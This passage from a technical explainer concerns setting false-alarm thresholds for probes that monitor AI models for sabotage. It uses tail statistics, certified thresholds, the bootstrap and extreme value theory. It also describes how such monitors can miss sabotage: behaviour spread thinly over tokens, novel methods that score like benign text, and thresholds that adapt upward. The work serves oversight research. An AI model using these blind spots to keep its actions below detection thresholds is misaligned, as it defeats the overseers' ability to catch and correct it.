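They also varied the threshold to see how much of the tail was useful. F1 generally peaked when only the top 5–10% of concept tokens exceeded the threshold. Lower thresholds caught more real concept tokens, but also so many other tokens that accuracy fell. A fixed setting of 10% for every concept beat the best alternative on seven of eight datasets, including the sarcastic posts and a set of computer-generated images. On the student essays, its F1 was 0.52, against 0.55 for the best alternative.

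Sparse autoencoder features were an exception. Detection with them was competitive, but worked about equally well whichever fraction of the tail the researchers used. They suggest this is because an autoencoder's training already suppresses weak responses and shrinks strong ones, which leaves less contrast between the strongest activations and moderate ones.

A developer who needs very rare false alarms can't learn much from these F1 scores. Suppose a detector sees 100 samples with a concept and 100 without it, catches 83 of the first group and wrongly flags 17 of the second. Its F1 is 0.83, as good as the best result in the table, but its false-positive rate is 17%. The 98th percentile that the researchers used to measure separation is also too low for this developer, since one token in 50 without the concept exceeds it, while the limit in the running example is one in a thousand.

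The concepts were also common. For most of the datasets, the researchers required at least 100 to 300 examples of each concept, and they used labeled examples to choose the direction, the layer and the threshold. A developer looking for sabotage has few or no natural examples to use for these choices. The study makes it plausible that concepts a model has learned well produce some very high scores, but only tests on sabotage can show whether sabotage is such a concept.

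A small experiment posted on an online forum gave mixed support to the idea that extreme activations are informative. It tested whether a sentence's subject, such as economics, and an attribute, such as being in Japanese, could be identified from the distribution of its activation values in six small Pythia and GPT-2 models. In four of the models, using only the extreme values raised the average F1 by 0.03 for subjects and 0.06 for attributes. This approach failed almost entirely in the two smallest Pythia models, for unknown reasons. The experiment also pooled the values of all coordinates, so it provides little evidence about the tail of any one score.

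### Rare behavior and extreme scores

Rare behavior does not necessarily produce extreme scores, even though both are improbable. A score measures how far an activation extends along one particular direction, not how often a behavior occurs.

A rare behavior can have ordinary probe scores. Suppose a model sabotages one transcript in a million by a method unlike any in the probe's training examples, and the affected tokens score the same as benign ones. A threshold that flags one in a thousand benign tokens will then flag only one in a thousand of the affected tokens. Being rare doesn't raise the behavior's scores, and collecting more benign data makes the threshold more precise but no better at detecting the sabotage.

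Harmless inputs can also have extreme scores. The clearest example is the massive activation at the start of a text, but the content of an input can cause them too. Goldberg and colleagues examined a photograph of a dog reflected in a car mirror and found fairly high scores for "person" in the same region as those for "animal", though nobody was in the picture. A sabotage probe might similarly give a high score to a benign transcript in which an engineer and a model discuss how someone could sabotage a program.

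Requiring two detectors to fire together may remove fewer of these false alarms than a developer hopes. Chapman and Farvardin found that pairs of features in an image network were nearly unrelated over their normal range but strongly correlated in the upper tail. They suggest that one striking part of an image can set off several features at once. If sabotage detectors behave the same way, their false alarms will tend to coincide. Two detectors that each fire on one benign token in a thousand would then both fire on more than the one in a million expected if they were independent.

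Finally, a behavior can be spread thinly over many tokens. Suppose benign token scores are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and sabotage raises the mean to 0.2 throughout a transcript of 10,000 tokens. About 10 tokens in a benign transcript score above the one-in-a-thousand threshold of 3.09, compared with about 19 in a sabotaged one, and no single high score looks unusual. The average score is far more informative. If the transcript contains the equivalent of 1,000 independent scores, its average has a standard deviation of about 0.03, and a shift of 0.2 is more than six times that. Whether a developer should raise an alarm on the highest score or on an average therefore depends on whether the behavior is concentrated or spread out.

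### A high AUROC with a low detection rate

Even a behavior that raises scores substantially may not raise them enough. Suppose that benign scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that scores for the target behavior are also normal, with the same standard deviation but a mean of 3. These could be scores for tokens or whole transcripts.

The difference between a random target score and a random benign one is normal with mean 3 and standard deviation √2. The AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive:

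AUROC = Φ(3/√2) ≈ 0.98

Φ(x) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below x. For a false-positive rate α, the threshold is the value zα that a fraction α of benign scores exceed, and the detection rate is

Φ(3 − zα)

The table gives this rate at several thresholds. In the last two columns, the benign scores follow the heavy-tailed Student's t distribution from earlier instead of a normal distribution, again with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The target scores are unchanged.

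| False-positive rate | Threshold, normal | Detection rate, normal | Threshold, heavy-tailed | Detection rate, heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 75% | 2.61 | 65% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.09 | 46% | 4.57 | 6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.72 | 24% | 7.50 | under 0.001% |
| 1 in a million | 4.75 | 4% | 19.2 | practically zero |

When benign scores are normally distributed, the detector catches 75% of target cases at a false-positive rate of 1%, but only 4% at a rate of one in a million. The typical target score of 3 exceeds 99.87% of benign scores, but is still below the threshold for a false-positive rate of one in a thousand.

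With the heavy-tailed benign scores, the AUROC is still about 0.98, and the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate falls only modestly, to 65%. At a false-positive rate of one in a thousand, the detection rate falls from 46% to 6%. A developer who tested both detectors only at the 1% rate would think they were similar, but the one with heavy-tailed scores would be nearly useless in the running example.

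If scores are normally distributed, detecting 75% of cases at a false positive rate of one in a million would require a mean target score of about 5.4 instead of 3. This would raise the AUROC only from 0.98 to about 0.9999, but it would make detection about 19 times as likely.

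## How many samples fix a tail quantile

Even if sabotage produces extreme scores, the developer in the running example has to set the threshold using only the highest few of 10,000 benign scores, so the actual firing rate may differ a good deal from the intended rate of one in a thousand. Statisticians can calculate the likely size of this difference without knowing the shape of the distribution.

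### The exceedance probability of an order statistic

Suppose the developer draws m independent benign scores from a continuous distribution and sets the threshold at the r-th largest, which is an order statistic of the sample. Let q be the threshold's exceedance probability, meaning the probability that a new benign score from the same distribution exceeds it. The distribution of q follows from a short argument.

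For each reference score, let u be the fraction of all possible benign scores that are higher. A randomly drawn score has a 5% chance of being in the top 5%, a 1% chance of being in the top 1%, and so on. So u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, whether the scores are normal, exponential or anything else. The r-th largest score has the r-th smallest u, and that value is q. For q to be at most x, at least r of the m scores must come from the top fraction x of the population. Each score does so with probability x, so

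P(q ≤ x) = Σⱼ C(m, j) xʲ (1 − x)ᵐ⁻ʲ, summed from j = r to m

Here C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j scores out of m. This formula defines the Beta(r, m − r + 1) distribution, which has

mean = r / (m + 1)

standard deviation / mean = √((m − r + 1) / (r(m + 2))) ≈ 1/√r

The approximation holds in the tail, where r is much smaller than m.

The quantile rule defined earlier puts the threshold at the eleventh-largest of the 10,000 scores, so that exactly ten reference scores exceed it. The exceedance probability of this threshold averages 11/10,001, or 0.11%. The calculations below use the tenth-largest score instead, because its average is 10/10,001, almost exactly the intended 0.1%. The relative standard deviation of its exceedance probability is about 1/√10, or 32%. In 95% of samples, the true exceedance probability is between 0.048% and 0.171%, so the probe might fire anywhere from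 half to 1.7 times as often as intended.

A threshold estimated from a large sample can still be inaccurate if few of the scores lie above it. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with 1,600 reference cases. With a target false-positive rate of 10%, about 160 of these cases lie above the threshold, and the actual rate is very unlikely to exceed 12%. With a target of 1%, only about 16 do, and an actual rate above 1.5% is quite possible.

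Bates and colleagues also stress that a threshold that is right on average can be wrong for a particular developer. The 0.1% figure is an average over all the samples the developer might have drawn. In 46% of those samples, the tenth-largest score has an exceedance probability above 0.1%, and a developer with only one sample can't tell whether theirs is among them.

### The error in the threshold itself

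The threshold also has an error on the scale of the scores. If Q is the true quantile for a fraction α, and f(Q) is the density of benign scores there, the standard error of the estimated threshold is approximately

√(α(1 − α)/m) / f(Q)

Banerjee and Chakrabarty (2025) use the same large-sample variance in a paper on estimating medians and other quantiles. The numerator is the usual error in a sample fraction. Dividing by the density turns that error into a distance along the score axis. Where scores are sparse, the threshold must move far to change the fraction above it.

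With 10,000 normal scores of standard deviation 1, the standard error is 0.013 at the median, 0.037 at the 1% quantile and 0.094 at the 0.1% quantile. With exponential scores, the errors at the same quantiles are 0.010, 0.10 and 0.32. Further into the tail, the formula's numerator shrinks, but the density in its denominator shrinks faster. The formula is only a rough approximation when ten scores lie above the threshold, and it requires a density that the developer would have to estimate from the same few scores. The Beta distribution of q is exact and doesn't require the density.

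These errors affect how much sabotage the probe catches. In the earlier example with normal scores, where the target behavior has a mean score of 3, a threshold at exactly 0.1% catches 46% of cases. Across the 95% range for the tenth-largest score, the detection rate varies from 38% to 53%.

Li and Yu (2026), in *Design-based causal inference for ROC curves*, analyze this effect in randomized experiments, where a control group takes the place of the benign data. The change in the detection rate equals the error in the exceedance probability times the ratio of the two densities at the threshold. In the normal example the ratio is about 118, so an error of 0.03 percentage points changes the detection rate by about 3.5 points. Li and Yu warn that the usual estimates of this ratio become unreliable where data are sparse, such as in the top 0.1%, and develop a separate estimator for the tail.

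### Certified thresholds

A developer who must stay under a false-positive limit can choose a higher threshold to allow for estimation error. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) gives a way to do this for any classifier that produces a score. Neyman-Pearson classification sets a firm limit on one kind of error and minimizes the other kind within that limit.

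They used a simulation to test the obvious method, which is to pick the lowest threshold that keeps the observed false-positive rate at or below 5%. They generated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 points each, half from a normal distribution with mean 0 and half from one with mean 2. The method kept the true rate below 5% in only about half of the data sets. Cross-validation, which averages the observed rate over five parts of the data, did no better.

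Their solution uses the binomial formula from above. The r-th largest score breaks the limit α when fewer than r of the m reference scores come from the top fraction α of the population. The probability of this is

P(q > α) = Σⱼ C(m, j) αʲ (1 − α)ᵐ⁻ʲ, summed from j = 0 to r − 1

The developer picks an acceptable risk δ, such as 5%, and uses the largest r for which this probability is at most δ. The r-th largest score is then a certified threshold, meaning that its exceedance probability is below α with confidence 1 − δ. In the running example, the risk that the exceedance probability is above 0.1% is 46% for the tenth-largest score, 6.7% for the sixth-largest and 2.9% for the fifth-largest. With δ = 5%, the developer should therefore use the fifth-largest score.

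The price is a lower detection rate. The fifth-largest score has an average exceedance probability of 0.05%, half of what the limit allows. At a threshold of exactly 0.05%, the detection rate in the normal example is 39% instead of 46%. With the heavy-tailed benign scores, it falls from 6% to 1%. A larger sample reduces this cost, as the following table shows for a limit of 0.1% at 95% confidence:

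| Reference scores | Certified threshold | Average exceedance probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2,995 | Largest score | 0.033% |
| 10,000 | 5th largest | 0.050% |
| 100,000 | 84th largest | 0.084% |
| 1,000,000 | 948th largest | 0.095% |

The guarantee requires benign data that wasn't used to train the probe. Training lowers the scores of the benign texts it uses, so a threshold based on those texts would be too low for new ones. Tong and colleagues split the benign data in half, train the classifier on one half and set the threshold on the other. The reference scores also have to be independent, so neighboring tokens can't be treated as separate samples. According to *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tied scores make the guarantee more cautious but still valid. This holds as long as the probe fires only on scores strictly above the threshold.

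The underlying idea is much older than machine learning. Bates and colleagues trace it to the statisticians Wilks, Wald and Tukey, who studied "tolerance regions", which are ranges that contain a stated share of a population with a stated level of confidence.

### The smallest sample that can certify a threshold

The highest threshold that a sample can supply is its largest score. With r = 1, the formula for the risk has a single term, (1 − α)ᵐ, which is the chance that no reference score comes from the top fraction α. This has to be at most δ. Taking logarithms gives the minimum sample size:

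m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

Tong and colleagues also state this minimum, but they swap two of the examples. The correct figures are 29 benign cases for a 10% limit at 95% confidence and 45 for a 5% limit at 90% confidence. The table gives the minimum at 95% confidence and the sample size that would put about 100 scores above the threshold, which would reduce the relative error to about 10%.

| False-positive limit | Minimum to certify any threshold | Sample for a relative error of 10% |
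|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 2,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 100,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1 million |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million | 100 million |

If the sample is smaller than the minimum, no observed score can serve as a certified threshold. For example, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* set no threshold for one monitor because there were only 23 independent benign cases.

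The minimum is close to 3/α in every row because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Doctors call this relationship the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* for surgeons who have not seen a particular complication. If the complication has not occurred in n operations, the upper 95% limit on its probability is about 3/n, provided n is above 30. For example, a surgeon who has done 300 operations without the complication can rule out only risks above about 1%.

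The rule also applies to false alarms at a threshold fixed in advance. For the monitors that flagged none of Alfano and colleagues' 3,217 benign sessions, it gives an upper limit of 0.09% on the false alarm rate. At that rate, a monitor would still raise thousands of false alarms in a system that handles millions of sessions a day.

A company with enough traffic can collect 3 million transcripts quickly, but it can't easily check that they are benign. If sabotage occurs in one transcript in a million, the sample will contain about three cases. A single unnoticed case with a high score can push the threshold too high, because the company can certify a one-in-a-million limit from this sample only by setting the threshold at the largest score.

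### Thousands of features

A developer who monitors the features of a sparse autoencoder has to set a threshold for each one. Suppose there are 16,384 features, and each threshold is the tenth-largest of 10,000 benign scores. The chance that a given feature will fire more than 2.7 times as often as intended is only about 0.006%, but if the errors are independent, about one of the 16,384 features will do so. About 80 will fire more than twice as often as intended, and about one will fire a fifth as often or less.

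Features that respond to similar text have related errors, especially if the developer uses the same 10,000 tokens for all of them. This doesn't change the expected number of bad thresholds, but it makes them cluster, so one sample might produce none and another might produce many.

The simplest correction divides the acceptable risk among the features. The chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is never more than the sum of their separate chances, whether or not they are independent. To be 95% confident that all 16,384 thresholds meet the 0.1% limit, the developer can therefore allow each one a risk of 0.05/16,384, or about three in a million. The minimum sample size becomes

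log(0.05/16,384) / log(0.999) ≈ 12,694

The 10,000 scores in the running example aren't enough for this, even if the developer sets every threshold at the largest score. But the number of scores required grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, so it is about four times the 2,995 needed for one feature.

Accurate thresholds for individual features can still produce too many alarms in total. If each of the 16,384 features fires on exactly 0.1% of benign tokens, about 16 features fire on the average benign token. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever any feature fires would be useless unless those firings were concentrated on very few tokens. To guarantee a combined rate of at most 0.1% without knowing how the features overlap, the developer would have to limit each feature's rate to about 6 in 100 million. Certifying all of those limits together at 95% confidence would take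 about 208 million independent benign scores. Combining the features into one score with a single threshold takes far fewer, again only 2,995.

### Thresholds chosen after looking at the data

The guarantee for the fifth-largest score assumes that the developer chose to use the fifth-largest before seeing the data. It no longer holds if the developer tries several thresholds and keeps one that happens to catch a known sabotage case with few false alarms. Selecting a feature by its test results causes the same problem. Suppose 16,384 features each fire on 0.3% of benign tokens, and the developer tests them all on 1,000 benign tokens. About 800 will produce no false alarms by luck. If the developer picks one of these and applies the rule of three to the same test, the resulting limit on its false-alarm rate no longer has 95% confidence.

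One remedy is to choose the feature and threshold on one set of data and measure the false-positive rate on a second set, which must stay unused until the choice is final. If the developer adjusts the threshold after seeing the result and tests on the second set again, that set becomes part of the selection process.

Bates and colleagues offer another remedy for a developer who wants to choose among thresholds for a single detector. They compute a limit for every order statistic such that, with the stated confidence, all the limits hold at once. The developer can then look at the whole list and pick any threshold. The table applies one version of their method, based on a result called the generalized Simes inequality, to the running example at 95% confidence:

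| Threshold | Upper limit if chosen in advance | Upper limit if chosen afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Largest score | 0.030% | 0.060% |
| 3rd largest | 0.063% | 0.088% |
| 5th largest | 0.092% | 0.115% |
| 10th largest | 0.157% | 0.185% |

A developer who wants this freedom and still needs to stay under 0.1% has to use the third-largest score instead of the fifth. This adjustment is small only because the method is most precise in the tail. The better-known Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality adds the same margin at every threshold. With 10,000 scores, that margin is about 1.4 percentage points, 14 times the 0.1% target.

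These limits hold for all thresholds at once when the detector is fixed, but they don't account for searching over many features or repeatedly retraining the probe. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) extends the approach from the false-positive rate to the share of alarms that are false, and its limits also hold for all thresholds at once.

### Limits of the bootstrap

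A developer might try bootstrapping instead of collecting a larger sample. To do this, they draw 10,000 scores at random from the original 10,000, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some scores appear several times and others not at all. They recompute the threshold on this new sample and repeat the process thousands of times. The spread of these thresholds is an estimate of the uncertainty.

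The bootstrap works reasonably well for the tenth-largest score but adds little to the binomial formula. About 97% of the bootstrap thresholds will be between the fifth- and seventeenth-largest original scores. The formula shows, without any resampling, that this interval contains the true one-in-a-thousand quantile in 94% of samples. Resampling a million times would make the bootstrap interval smoother but wouldn't add any new benign scores.

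Further into the tail, the bootstrap fails because no resample can contain a score above the original maximum. Horowitz (2018), in *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics*, explains the failure with an example from Bickel and Freedman. The chance that a resample of size n includes the original maximum at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%

The maximum appears to stay the same in 63% of resamples, and it falls in the rest. A new sample of the same size would have a higher maximum half of the time.

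Suppose the developer wants the one-in-100,000 quantile and has 10,000 scores. The true quantile has a 90% chance of being above every score in the sample. If it is, the entire bootstrap interval is too low, however many times the developer resamples. The interval may still look precise because it is narrow, but it is narrow only because the same top score keeps reappearing in the resamples.

Some versions of the bootstrap handle the maximum better by drawing fewer scores than the original sample contains. Horowitz describes one that works under much weaker conditions than the ordinary bootstrap, and *moonboot* (2024), an R package, implements several. Drawing 1,000 scores at a time from the 10,000 can show how much the maximum of 1,000 scores varies. But the developer needs to estimate a quantile beyond the largest of the 10,000 scores, and smaller resamples don't contain scores that high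 either. Estimating it requires more data or an assumption about the shape of the tail.

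## Extrapolating beyond the sample with extreme value theory

Extreme value theory supplies an assumption about the shape of the tail that holds approximately for a wide range of distributions. Engineers use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Similarly, a developer can use it to estimate the score that one benign token in a million exceeds from only 10,000 scores. In *Bridging Heavy Tails and Artificial Intelligence*, de Carvalho and Richards (2026) trace the theory's roots to the 1920s and 1930s and write that it had no meaningful connection to AI until nearly a century later.

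### The limit of the maximum

Let Mₙ be the largest of n independent scores from the same distribution. Mₙ tends to rise as n grows, so to find a stable limit one subtracts a constant bₙ and divides by another constant aₙ, both of which may depend on n. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem is about what happens next. If the distribution of (Mₙ − bₙ)/aₙ approaches any limit other than a single fixed value, that limit has the form

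G(x) = exp(−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ))

wherever the expression in square brackets is positive. Here μ sets the location, σ sets the scale, and ξ is the shape parameter. When ξ = 0, the formula becomes exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/σ)).

Gruffaz, Fawad and Nevalainen (2026), in *Extreme Binary Classification*, compare this to the central limit theorem, which gives averages a normal distribution largely regardless of what is being averaged. Maxima instead have a family of limiting distributions, and ξ determines which one applies.

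The exponential distribution shows how such a limit arises. If a score exceeds x with probability e^(−x), it exceeds log n + x with probability e^(−x)/n. The maximum stays below that level only if all n scores do, so

P(Mₙ ≤ log n + x) = (1 − e^(−x)/n)ⁿ → exp(−e^(−x))

This is the formula for ξ = 0, with μ = 0 and σ = 1.

### Excesses over a high level

A sample of 10,000 scores has only one maximum, which is too little to estimate three parameters. A second theorem makes it possible to use all the highest scores. It bears the names of Pickands, Balkema and de Haan, whose proofs *On Tail Decay Rate Estimation of Loss Function Distributions* (2023) dates to 1974 and 1975. Take a high level u and look only at the scores X above it. The amount by which a score passes u is its excess. For any distribution that the first theorem covers, as u approaches the top of the distribution,

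P(X − u > y | X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The right-hand side defines the generalized Pareto distribution. Its scale σ depends on u, but ξ has the same value as in the first theorem. The approximation error shrinks toward zero for all values of y at once.

If ξ is below zero, scores have an upper limit, at u + σ/|ξ|. The uniform distribution is an example, with ξ = −1.

If ξ is zero, the excesses follow an exponential distribution, and the probability that an excess is larger than y is e^(−y/σ). Raising the threshold by a fixed amount therefore always divides the exceedance probability by the same factor. This holds exactly for exponential scores and approximately for normal scores far enough into the tail.

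If ξ is above zero, the tail is heavy. Far out in the tail, making exceedances ten times rarer means multiplying the threshold by a fixed factor rather than adding a fixed amount. *Neural Networks for Extreme Quantile Regression* (2022) gives the Pareto and Student's t distributions as examples of heavy-tailed distributions. Student's t with 5 degrees of freedom has ξ = 1/5, which is why its quantiles rose so steeply in the earlier comparison.

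### Peaks over threshold, step by step

The standard way to apply the second theorem is called peaks over threshold. Suppose the developer in the running example wants a threshold that only one benign token in a million exceeds.

1. **Choose the level u.** It should be high enough for the theorem to apply but low enough to leave a reasonable number of scores above it. With n = 10,000 scores, the developer might choose u so that the top 1%, or k = 100 scores, lie above it. Subtracting u from each gives the excesses y₁, …, yₖ.

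2. **Fit the distribution.** The usual method is maximum likelihood, which picks the σ and ξ that make the observed excesses most probable. A computer searches for the values that maximize

   −k log σ − (1 + 1/ξ) Σ log(1 + ξyᵢ/σ)

3. **Compute the threshold.** A fraction k/n of the scores exceed u, so the estimated probability that a new score exceeds u + y is (k/n)(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ). Setting this equal to the target probability p and solving for the threshold T = u + y gives

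   T = u + (σ/ξ)[((n/k)p)^(−ξ) − 1]

   When ξ = 0, this becomes T = u + σ log(k/(np)).

4. **Check the fit.** The developer can plot the observed excesses against the fitted quantiles and run a goodness-of-fit test such as Anderson–Darling, which gives extra weight to the ends of the distribution. They should also repeat the fit for several values of u. If the theorem applies at all of them, the estimates of ξ should agree apart from random error.

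A well-known alternative for the second step is the Hill estimator, which works on ratios of scores:

ξ = (1/k) Σ log(X₍ᵢ₎ / X₍ₖ₊₁₎), summed from i = 1 to k

Here X₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th largest score. If the tail follows a power law, the excesses of the log scores are exponentially distributed with mean ξ, so the average excess estimates ξ. The Hill estimator is much more precise than maximum likelihood when that assumption is true. With 100 excesses and ξ = 0.2, its standard error is about 0.02, compared with 0.12 for maximum likelihood.

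But the Hill estimator always gives a positive ξ, even when the tail is exponential or bounded. Adding a constant to every score also changes the estimate. Suppose the excesses above u = 4 are exponential with σ = 0.5, so the true ξ is zero. The Hill estimate will average about 0.11. If the developer adds 10 to every score and to u, the average drops to about 0.03, although the tail has the same shape. The zero point of a linear probe is arbitrary, since training sets an added constant along with the weights. Maximum likelihood on the excesses doesn't have this problem, because subtracting u removes the constant.

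### Three thresholds from one sample

Suppose the developer has u = 4 and finds σ = 0.5. The table gives the threshold for three values of ξ.

| Target exceedance probability | ξ = −0.2 | ξ = 0 | ξ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 5.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5.5 | 6.3 | 7.8 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5.9 | 7.5 | 11.5 |
| 1 in a million | 6.1 | 8.6 | 17.3 |

The choice of ξ makes little difference to the threshold for an exceedance rate of one in a thousand, which ten of the 10,000 scores exceed. At a rate of one in a million, the highest threshold across the same choices of ξ is almost three times the lowest.

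The data can hardly tell these three cases apart. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, gives the standard error of the maximum likelihood estimate of ξ, a result from 1987 that holds for large samples when ξ is above −0.5:

(1 + ξ)/√k

With 100 excesses and a true ξ of zero, the standard error of the estimated ξ is 0.1. An estimate of zero would have a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.2, which covers every value of ξ in the table.

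Using the threshold from the wrong column leads to either too many false alarms or missed sabotage. If the developer sets the threshold at 6.1 but ξ is really 0.2, about one benign token in 2,100 will exceed it instead of one in a million. If the developer sets it at 17.3 but ξ is really −0.2, the probe will miss all sabotage that scores between 6.5 and 17.3, even though no benign token can score above 6.5.

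The table somewhat exaggerates the uncertainty because it holds σ fixed. Samples that give too high an estimate of ξ tend to give too low an estimate of σ, and the two errors partly cancel. With this cancellation included, the threshold of 8.6 has a standard error of about 1.7, which is still very large.

An estimate of ξ can be inaccurate even when the fit is good. Zhou tested whether adding noise to a language model's input changed the tail of its toxicity scores. With 100 excesses in each condition, the estimates of ξ were 0.69 without noise and 0.97 with a moderate amount, and the Anderson–Darling test rejected neither fit. When Zhou repeated the experiment with 15 times as many prompts, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, so the apparent effect had been almost entirely sampling error. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.1 in ξ between two samples with 80% probability requires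 at least 1,570 excesses from each.

More data reduces both the uncertainty and the need to extrapolate. With 10,000 excesses, the standard error of the one-in-a-million threshold falls from 1.7 to 0.17. If those excesses are the top 1% of the sample, the developer needs a million benign scores. With about three million, the developer could certify a one-in-a-million limit without any assumption about the tail.

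Another option is to assume that ξ is zero and estimate only σ, which is then the average excess. The standard error of the threshold falls to about 0.46 without any new data, but that figure is valid only if ξ is zero. If ξ is actually 0.2 and σ is 0.5, benign tokens will exceed 8.6 about 54 times in a million.

### Other sources of instability

The standard errors above also assume that the excesses follow a generalized Pareto distribution exactly, which is usually not true at any finite u. Lowering u gives more excesses and a more precise estimate, but it brings in scores from the body of the distribution, where the generalized Pareto approximation is less accurate.

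To illustrate the trade-off, suppose that benign scores are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the true one-in-a-million quantile is 4.75. The last two columns of the table show what a developer would get with unlimited data by fitting a generalized Pareto distribution to the mean and variance of the excesses. The standard error is for a maximum likelihood fit to 10,000 scores.

| Scores used | Excesses in 10,000 scores | Standard error of ξ | Threshold with unlimited data | Actual exceedance probability |
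|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1,000 | 0.03 | 4.15 | 17 in a million |
| Top 1% | 100 | 0.09 | 4.62 | 1.9 in a million |
| Top 0.1% | 10 | 0.30 | 4.73 | 1.1 in a million |

Fitting the top 10% gives a precise estimate that is wrong by a factor of 17. Raising the threshold to the top 0.1% removes nearly all of that bias but leaves only ten excesses, which are far too few to estimate ξ.

The bias arises because normal tails approach their limiting form slowly. The limiting ξ is zero, but the best fit to the top 1% has ξ of about −0.09, which implies that no score can exceed 6.3, although normal scores have no upper bound. Fixing ξ at zero causes the opposite error. The fit to the top 1% then gives a threshold of 5.45, which only about one in 40 million benign scores exceeds. This wastes detection power, though it may be the safer mistake for a developer who mainly wants to avoid false alarms.

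Convergence is also slow for log-normal scores, whose logarithms are normally distributed. Gruffaz and colleagues exclude these scores from their main theorem for this reason, and describe their analysis as an optimistic scenario.

**A rare kind of benign text may be missing from the sample.** Suppose one token in 100,000 comes from encoded data, with scores around 50, and all other scores are normally distributed as before. A sample of 10,000 has a 90% chance of containing no encoded data. The fit will then look just as good as if encoded data didn't exist, and the threshold will be around 4.6. Once the detector is in use, encoded data alone will set off ten false alarms per million tokens. The true one-in-a-million quantile is about 51, and no analysis of the other scores could reveal this. Gruffaz and colleagues warn that their method may struggle when scores form several separate clusters,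 and suggest sorting the data into clusters first, but this only helps with clusters that are in the sample.

**The scale of the scores affects the fit.** Squeezing raw scores into the range from 0 to 1 changes ξ, so it can change an extrapolated threshold, although it doesn't change which tokens a rank-based threshold flags. For example, if raw scores have an exponential tail with σ = 0.5, ξ is zero on the raw scale but −0.5 on the squeezed scale, where scores pile up just below 1. The two fits would agree with unlimited data, but with 100 excesses they can give different thresholds.

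Scores close to their upper limit can badly distort the estimate. Zhou scored text from the model Mistral-Nemo with Detoxify, a toxicity classifier whose output runs from 0 to 1. Of the highest 1% of scores, 9% were above 0.95. Maximum likelihood gave ξ = −1.01, close to the value for a uniform distribution, which has a hard upper limit. Zhou then removed the limit by converting each score s to log(s/(1 − s)), and the estimate changed to −0.18. A developer who has the probe's raw scores can avoid the problem by fitting those.

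Scores that take only whole-number values, such as the number of suspicious tokens in a transcript, may not satisfy the theorems' conditions. For some common count distributions, including the Poisson and geometric, no choice of aₙ and bₙ gives the rescaled maximum a non-degenerate limiting distribution. As stated above, both theorems also assume that scores are independent.

### Detectors that use the theory

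For about a decade, researchers have used extreme value theory to set thresholds for neural networks. Ordinary image classifiers assign every picture to a class they know, even if it shows something new. OpenMax, which Bendale and Boult introduced in 2016, lets a classifier reject pictures that fit no known class. For each class, it measures how far the activations of correctly classified training pictures are from their average, and fits an extreme value distribution to the largest distances. A new picture whose distance is extreme for every class probably belongs to none of them.

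SPOT, which Siffer and colleagues published in 2017, applies peaks over threshold to a continuous stream of measurements. It computes a threshold from an initial batch and raises an alarm for each value above it. SPOT treats values between u and the threshold as normal, adds them to the excesses, and refits the distribution. This lets the threshold improve as data arrive, but it would also let sabotage with moderately high scores raise the threshold over time.

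*Understanding Parameter Saliency via Extreme Value Theory* (Wang and Sato, 2023) used the method to find which filters in an image network cause a given mistake. An older method ranks filters by how many standard deviations each filter's score is above that filter's average, which implicitly assumes that scores are normally distributed. Wang and Sato instead fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the top 10% of each filter's scores and ranked filters by the estimated probability of a score at least as high as the one observed. On a standard image collection, the two rankings were about equally good at identifying filters whose removal corrected mistakes, but the new ranking was less biased toward filters at particular depths in the network.

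#### SPADE and its guarantee

*Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (Atienza, Labreuche and colleagues, 2025) proposes SPADE, a detector with a mathematical guarantee. SPADE is meant to reject images unlike the training data and adversarial images, which someone has altered slightly to fool the classifier. For each training image, it computes the distance between the image's activations and those of its k-th nearest neighbor in the same class. It then fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the largest distances in each class. If a new image is farther from its predicted class than the quantile for a chosen error rate τ, the classifier abstains.

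The guarantee concerns an attacker who alters a training image of a dog, say, until the classifier labels it a cat. If the altered image's activations are still far from those of cats, SPADE rejects it. To avoid rejection, the attacker has to move the activations to within some distance d of a cat's. The original dog was at least a distance D from that cat, so the activations must move by at least D − d. Suppose that changing the image by an amount ε never moves the activations by more than Kε, where K is known as the Lipschitz constant. Then the attacker must change the image by at least

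ε ≥ (D − d)/K

SPADE takes D and d from its fitted distributions, and the result holds with probability at least 1 − τ. The result is not very informative if K is very large, as it can be for deep networks, so Atienza and colleagues also prove a version that uses the value of K near each training image. Both versions assume the fitted distributions are correct, and neither covers a model whose behavior changes while its inputs look ordinary.

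In tests on ImageNet, a large image collection, SPADE came second overall to a simpler method that uses the same kind of distance without fitting a distribution. To catch 95% of unfamiliar images, SPADE had to reject between 25% and 85% of the normal ones, depending on the set of unfamiliar images. But SPADE needed less data. When the researchers discarded most of the training images in a smaller collection, SPADE's performance stayed stable while the simpler method's deteriorated, particularly for unfamiliar images that resembled the training data.

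#### Product inspection and pricing errors

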